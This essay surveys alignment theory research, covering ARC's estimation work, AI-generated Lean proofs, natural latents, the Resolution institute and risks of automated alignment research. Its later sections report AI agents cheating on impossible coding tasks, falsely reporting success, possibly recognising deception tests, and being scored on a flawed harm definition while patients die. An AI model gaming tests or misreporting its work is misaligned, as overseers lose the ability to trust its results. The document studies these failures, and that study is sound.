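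Real text depends on many things at once, such as the topic, the speaker and the grammar, so a single three-state machine is a very poor model of it. In 2026 Shai and colleagues studied data generated by several hidden processes together. With five three-state processes, a joint belief has 3⁵ = 243 probabilities and needs 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 2 dimensions each, or 10 in total. Keeping the beliefs separate loses no information if the processes are independent given what the observer has seen, but otherwise it makes predictions slightly worse. Trained transformers used separate beliefs when this lost no information. Early in training they tended to use them even when it made their predictions somewhat less accurate.

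If large language models do the same, an auditor might be able to study one belief, such as whether the model thinks it is being tested, without decoding all the others. But these experiments used small transformers and artificial data, where the researchers knew the hidden process and could calculate the correct beliefs. Nobody knows all the hidden states behind human writing, so researchers can't do the same calculation for a large language model. They can still use the theory to guess what signs of a particular belief to look for, but they have no exact prediction to compare with their measurements.

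### A formal notion of explanation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, started much closer to the search for exact definitions. It wanted to define exactly what it means to explain a network's behavior. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposed heuristic arguments as a third option alongside interpretability and formal verification. Like a proof, a heuristic argument is written in a formal language, but its conclusion is an estimate that further arguments can change. It treats quantities as independent until someone points out a connection between them.

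One use would be to estimate the chance of a rare catastrophe. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only when an AI's output meets three conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold for one input in 10¹⁸. It would take about 10¹⁸ runs on random inputs to see a single case, but only roughly 3 million to estimate the conditions separately. If someone then shows that two of the conditions tend to occur together, the estimate has to rise.

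ARC tried for some time to state what a good estimator of this kind must do. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explored the principle that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If it can predict that its estimate is too low, it should already have raised the estimate. The paper reports difficulty turning this principle into a precise condition that an estimator could be shown to meet.

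According to *Competing with sampling* (2025), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) previously had no particular benchmark for judging whether its methods were good enough. In 2025 it chose random sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that every network has a short explanation an algorithm can use to reason from the network's structure and estimate its average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same computing time.

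The first version of the principle had a loophole, because the "explanation" could simply contain the answer. ARC closed it by requiring the same explanation to work for a randomly chosen question about the network. "Reasoning from the network's structure" still has no formal definition. For example, suppose an algorithm had estimated from its argument that a network's average output is 0, then ran the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and got 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. ARC's kind of algorithm must answer 100/2ⁿ, because its argument gives no reason to expect the same result on the other inputs.

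### Wide random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies simple layered networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Its algorithm estimates a network's average output by calculating how the whole distribution of inputs changes from layer to layer, without running the network.

In the first layer, each neuron adds up many normally distributed inputs, so its total is also normally distributed. If the total has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its average after ReLU is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. A sampler with 1,000 runs would typically be off by about 0.018. In later layers the totals are only approximately normal, so the algorithm tracks their cumulants. The first two orders are the means and covariances, and higher orders measure departures from a normal distribution.

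If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K in networks of width n, its mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ. With K = 3, doubling the width cuts the error to an eighth. Wu and colleagues prove that their best version needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU, and a fairly high target accuracy.

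On ReLU networks of width 256, the algorithm was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight layers, the version that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. These figures count arithmetic operations. In running time, the algorithm is often slower than sampling, because ARC hasn't seriously tried to optimise the code.

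The most encouraging result for safety was in estimating the probability of rare events. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. Ordinary sampling with the same amount of computation would nearly always produce no cases. ARC had already studied rare outputs in small language models, as Jacob Hilton describes in the talk *Low probability estimation*. Methods that used the model's internals beat ordinary sampling there too, but a method that searched for inputs likely to produce the rare output did best.

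The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had published the algorithm's basic method in 2022, but a straightforward version of it has an error that doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues found the cause by analysing the error mathematically. A neuron's correlation with itself stays large however wide the network is, so the algorithm has to treat such terms separately. When they removed this separate treatment and a related correction, the error stopped falling with width, as the analysis had predicted. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the group discovered these details only because it had started trying to beat sampling.

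Depth is the main weakness. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. ARC ran a public contest in 2026 whose first phase used networks 256 wide and 32 deep, which makes L/n eight times as large as in the four-layer networks. With K = 3, the conjectured limit on the error is 512 times as large. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in that phase tended to be variations of sampling. For the second phase, the organisers chose networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep to make methods like ARC's more competitive. L/n in these networks is the same as in the four-layer networks.

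*A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, reports similar results. In one entrant's measurements, the advantage of tracking third-order cumulants fell from 46-fold at a depth of 4 to 1.3-fold at a depth of 32. Several teams found the calculation more useful for improving a sampler than for replacing it. Many of the best entrants published nothing, so the survey can't show what the leading methods were.

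### From ten parameters to 432

Safety depends on networks that have learned something, which random networks haven't. ARC's algorithm works because departures from a normal distribution are small in a wide random network, but training can make particular departures large. *AlgZoo* presents very small trained networks that ARC has tried to explain, including some that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

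The smallest of these networks takes two numbers and has 10 parameters. The researchers used the weights to divide the possible inputs into six regions. The network is always right in four of them. In the other two, it compares the numbers using two coefficients that should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048. This makes it wrong on about 1/(2π × 2,048) of all inputs, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. Estimating the error rate this accurately by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

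A network with 32 parameters took considerably more work, and ARC believes it more or less understands it. The next network it studied closely has 432 parameters and is right 95.3% of the time on lists of ten numbers. The researchers identified neurons that compute the largest number so far, and others that compute the largest number with one item left out. They used this idea to build a larger network by hand that was right 99% of the time. ARC's standard for understanding a network is stricter than many people's, and the researchers did not meet it because they couldn't use what they knew to calculate the trained network's accuracy. Most of its neurons were still unexplained, and their approximations had errors they couldn't account for.

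The definition is useful here because it rules out a plausible account that leaves most of the network unexplained. It is also very hard to meet. *AlgZoo* says that matching the accuracy of sampling on the 432-parameter network would be a major research breakthrough, and commercial language models have billions of times as many parameters.

ARC doesn't expect people to find such explanations by hand. It wants an algorithm to build them during training and update them whenever the network's weights change. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director describes this as two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, which the director thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the regularity, which the director thinks is less likely than not. The director estimates a chance of about 10% that ARC will achieve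 its most ambitious goals in time, and thinks that if the approach fails, this has a good chance of becoming clear within 6 to 12 months.

### Precision and reach

The work on belief states is the clearest case of theory coming first, because researchers had an exact picture before anyone looked inside the network. Elhage and colleagues mostly observed first and calculated afterwards. ARC had definitions for years before it had results, which came once it adopted a target that an experiment could measure. Its experience supports Altair's critics, who doubted that research on exact concepts could safely put off testing for years. It also partly supports Altair, because ARC probably would not have chosen that target without its earlier work on what an explanation is.

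Shai and colleagues made the most precise of these predictions, a fractal, which they could predict because they had written the process that generated the data. This prediction has also had the least practical use. Sparse autoencoders don't require knowledge of that process, so researchers could apply them to commercial models within two years of the toy model. But without that knowledge, nobody can check whether the features they find are the right ones. The toy model is still the only one of these ideas that has clearly led to a tool for examining a commercial model before release, and the tool's evidence was one input among many.

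ARC's test has an advantage over both because anyone can run a network on random inputs, whatever the network's size and training data, and check an estimate without knowing the true features or the hidden process. The test fails only for the rarest events. To check their main results, Wu and colleagues ran each network on about 17 billion samples, but even that many would probably miss a failure that happens once in a trillion cases. For failures that rare, developers would have to trust the method because it had worked on more common ones, or because someone had proved that it works.

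## What changes when machines prove theorems and run experiments

Proofs have become much easier to get. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model, and it is 17 million lines long in the proof-checking language Lean. Lesser results now cost little. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists solutions to problems on which the main result had not advanced for at least a decade. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI reported spending under $2,000 on each but gave no figure for failed attempts.

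AI agents have also begun to design and run experiments on neural networks. Definition-finding and physics-style modelling both still depend on somebody saying exactly what they want, so easier proofs won't necessarily favour the first, or easier experiments the second.

### What a proof checker certifies

Lean can check that a proof is valid and proves the stated theorem, but it can't check that the statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives an example. Someone writes Fermat's Last Theorem as "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ". The statement compiles, but it is false because the natural numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

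The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks, which volunteers completed within a day:

1. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's main library.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
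4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Only the vetting of the statement required anyone to understand the Riemann hypothesis.

Proof checkers can have faults too. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents have found errors in Lean's own checker. Lean now comes with four more checkers. Claude wrote one of them under heavy supervision and proved, assuming that standard set theory is consistent, that the checker's method can't accept a false proof. A mistake in a proof would now have to get past several separate programs, so an error is more likely to be in the statement being proved.

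Some statements are very hard to vet. In October the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is the proof itself, since a mistake in defining one of the groups would probably have made the theorem false. This reasoning works because mathematicians already believed the classification, so it would not give the same support to the definitions in a new theorem about AI safety.

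A paper can also come with a valid formal proof of something other than its main theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 290 of them with Lean code. For around 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader could easily assume so.

### A theorem about harm

Here is an invented example of how this could go wrong in alignment. An AI controls the ventilators on a hospital ward, and its developers want to prove that it never harms a patient. Let o(s, a) be a patient's blood oxygen an hour after the AI takes action a in situation s, and let "wait" mean leaving everything as it is. The developers define harm as making a patient worse off than waiting would:

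a harms the patient in situation s if o(s, a) < o(s, wait)

They then prove that an AI that always waits never harms anyone. If it did, o(s, wait) would be less than itself, which is impossible. The proof is valid, so any proof checker would accept it. But this AI would leave the ventilator off while a patient suffocated, which is the case the hospital most needs to rule out.

Suppose the developers instead compare each action with the best one available for that patient. Waiting then counts as harm whenever a ventilator would have helped. But if two patients need the only free ventilator, every action harms at least one of them, so no AI can meet the new standard. A theorem-proving system could prove this in seconds, before the developers had built anything.

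Machines that prove theorems quickly therefore help with definitions too, because they let researchers see what follows from each one. They could even have exposed the fault in the original definition, if somebody had asked whether an AI could count as harmless under it while patients die for lack of treatment. In a real safety theorem, that question might concern one line among thousands.

### A conjecture about natural latents

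AI has already settled at least one conjecture that alignment theorists had posed and failed to resolve. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever some latent nearly meets the looser conditions for a natural latent, another nearly meets the strict ones. They published a proof in 2025, but Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours of trying to improve it, as they recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*.

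In 2026 Lorell got language models to prove the conjecture in Lean, which took about a month. The theorem applies to two sets of observations. If a latent falls short of the looser conditions by a total of ε bits, then some function of the data falls short of the strict ones by at most Cε, for some constant C. In the first version C was 1,771, so an error of 0.001 bits could grow to 1.77 bits, more than the information in a coin flip. Lorell's readers, also using AI, reduced C to 698, then 96, then below 7. A computer calculation showed that C must be above 2.

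AI also helped to refute a neater version of the conjecture, in which the function has to leave no more shared information unexplained than the latent does. Suppose X is a fair coin flip and Y copies it nine times out of ten. A latent that reveals X 1% of the time, and otherwise reveals nothing, explains a little of what X and Y share and has a redundancy error of 0.0047 bits. Any function of the data that explains as much has an error of at least 0.469 bits, which is 100 times as large. If the latent reveals X 0.1% of the time, the ratio is 1,000. The ratio keeps growing as that probability shrinks, so the function's error can't be bounded by a constant multiple of the latent's error.

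One reader had written a formal version of the original conjecture, without AI, before the new proof appeared. The proof also established that version, which is good evidence that it proves the right thing. The reader who used AI to extend the result to more than two sets of observations checked the definitions and was satisfied, but then noticed that the theorem covered only a weaker kind of latent. This kind can be worked out from all the sets but one, whereas the reader had wanted latents that can be worked out from any single set. The two kinds are the same when there are only two sets, so the mistake was easy to miss. The reader later proved the intended version.

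Wentworth and Lorell wrote in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* that their proof brought new insights into natural latents, but the proof was wrong. The machine's proof is correct, but Lorell thought it too ugly to write out in prose and hadn't studied it closely when he announced it.

Mathematicians face the same gap between certainty and understanding. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide to the proof, yet it assumes thirteen hypotheses without proving them. After AI solved a famous problem about the six-dimensional sphere, the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Kakaes, in *Transformation*, that a formal proof was making mathematicians confident of the result, but that the effort to digest the argument had only started.

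This matters more to someone looking for a definition than to someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the value of formal work comes from adjusting concepts until they suit their purpose. A theorist who hasn't followed a proof has little idea which part of a definition to adjust. The new theorem also leaves open whether natural latents describe the concepts inside real networks. One of the people who worked hardest to improve it doubted that it was particularly important to the wider research programme.

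### Agents that choose experiments

Running an experiment used to require a programmer as well as an idea. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated the two to measure how well AI chooses experiments. A "Researcher", either an AI model or one of 24 human experts, described each experiment in words, and a fixed AI "Coder" wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. Every Researcher had the same Coder and 40 hours on a single AI chip. The eight tasks included choosing training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts.

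Claude Opus 5.5 typically needed less than half as much computing as the best expert on each task to reach the same score, making it 2.3 times as efficient. This estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores relative to the experts have taken nearly 15 months to double.

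Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and easily verified results. They also gave the Researcher its problem, and choosing a problem is much harder to score. Anthropic tried to score this by asking AI safety researchers to rate model-written research proposals. At first, the researchers agreed with each other's ratings only 53% of the time, barely better than a coin flip. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion and after Anthropic kept only the confident ratings. The best model matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time.

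AI agents already run alignment experiments. At Anthropic, agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure. Their best method for reducing deception beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. These results are impressive, but the evidence comes from safety benchmarks and a behavioural audit, which are proxies. A model might score better on a deception test because it deceives less, or because it has become better at recognising tests.

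### Definitions and scores

If machines can produce proofs easily, definitions worth proving something about become the scarce resource. Researchers in agent foundations can fairly say that this makes their skill more valuable. But their main difficulty has been finding such definitions rather than proving theorems about them, and nobody yet has the correct definition of "goal", for example.

Easier experiments, on the other hand, help any theory that predicts something measurable, including theories built on exact definitions. Kirchner suggested testing condensation by training two autoencoders from different starting points and comparing their concepts, which today's AI agents could do routinely. Such experiments can't help a theory of agency that makes no predictions about existing systems.

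This is the more persuasive of the two arguments, because an experiment can reveal a problem nobody had thought of, while a proof establishes only the statement someone chose to prove. In a simulated ward, an AI that always waits would fail as soon as a patient stopped breathing. But an agent running thousands of simulations needs a score to aim for. If the developers based that score on their original definition of harm, the agent would report a perfect result, and anyone who read the score without watching the simulation would miss the deaths.

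### Resolution

In 2026, researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team founded Resolution, the largest attempt to combine automated proof with automated experiment. It has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, of which $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs.

Resolution's founders expect AI agents to produce a great deal of research that only looks like progress. They want to use theory to filter it out, by requiring ideas to make sense mathematically as well as pass experiments. Resolution wrote at its launch that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". The number is rhetorical, but the point is sound for rare failures. If a system fails in one case out of 10,000, a thousand random tests have about a 90% chance of missing the failure, whereas a proof covers every case in its model of the system.

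The founders concede that their proofs will be about simplified versions of real systems, so an experiment could always add confidence. They hope to prove, for example, that under certain assumptions a training method makes unsafe behaviour rare enough once it has enough data and training time. They don't expect to prove this for neural networks. They also say that "the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions", and that AI models don't yet have the judgement of the best human researchers. They plan to bring many experts together and collect data on how those experts choose definitions, partly so that models can learn from it.

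One early result suits this approach well. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that Resolution's agents produced a formal proof of resolution of singularities, Hironaka's theorem, on which singular learning theory depends. A researcher and several agents first wrote a 112-page plan that closely followed the existing literature. The agents then wrote roughly 600,000 lines of Lean in about a week, at an estimated cost of $135,000. Resolution has already used the result to extend parts of the theory. But mathematicians had settled the definitions and the proof long ago. The doubts about singular learning theory concern whether gradient descent behaves like a Bayesian learner and whether the sampler can be trusted.

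Resolution also has an agent foundations team, which includes Garrabrant, Demski and Eisenstat. Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* lists projects on concepts (building on condensation), trust and legitimacy, and the foundations of game theory. The team joined partly to speed up its research with AI, but Gillen isn't sure how much this will help. This doubt seems reasonable, because "better foundations for game theory" is not yet a statement that anyone could prove, unlike the exact conjecture Lorell could give a language model.

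Gillen also thinks the team's work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and that slowing the race towards it generally matters more than technical research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI developers' plans for alignment, is more pessimistic. At a conference in August, he told Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, that aligning a superintelligence was more or less beyond current human institutions. Irving strongly disagreed, according to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026).

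### Mistakes that reviewers miss

Irving had already co-written one of the most careful arguments against relying on automated alignment research, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). It argues that people could end up confident that a dangerous system is safe even if the AI agents are not trying to sabotage anything.

Research tasks can be crisp, meaning that experts can agree on whether an answer is right, or fuzzy, meaning that they often can't. Proving a theorem is crisp. Deciding what an honesty test on today's model implies about a much more capable one is fuzzy, and people may be systematically wrong about it. If developers train agents on human approval, the agents' remaining mistakes will tend to be those that reviewers don't notice. This is the problem of over-optimising a reward model, with the reviewers' approval as the proxy.

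Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine one that saves a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", a name the model under test can read. Current mistakes are often blatant. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to become harder to catch as tasks become harder to check.

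Even a collection of sound papers can mislead. Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming, then reads ten papers whose results are each twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰ to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption, and after reading them the reviewer still thinks there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false and the papers are worthless. The probability of scheming is then about 5%, roughly fifty times higher. Agents with the same weights and training data are especially likely to share assumptions.

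Other sciences recover from errors like this by trying again. Physicists believed for decades in an ether that carried light, until experiments helped change their minds. Developers who release a dangerous system because of a mistaken safety assessment may not get a second try.

Bowkis and colleagues discuss two remedies. Developers could train agents on tasks that are easy to check and hope the skill carries over, but they would need a way to predict whether it does. They could also break hard judgements into easier ones, for example by having two AIs debate in front of a human judge. Existing methods for this rely on a person judging each piece correctly, and they have no good way of combining uncertain judgements that may all be wrong for the same reason.

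Formal proof avoids part of this problem, which is the best argument for Resolution's strategy. A reviewer can run a checker on a Lean proof instead of having to be persuaded by it. But choosing a definition is a fuzzy task, and so is judging whether a theorem's assumptions hold for a real network. If a hundred valid theorems use the same faulty definition of harm, none of them rules out the harms that definition misses.

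Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents research problems that people solved only after the agents' training data ends, so that researchers can compare the agents' answers with the human ones. Theorists could use the same method to test how well agents find definitions, using concepts that mathematicians have only recently defined. A good score would be encouraging, but nobody could yet run the test on "goal" or "harm", because neither has an agreed definition to compare the answers with.
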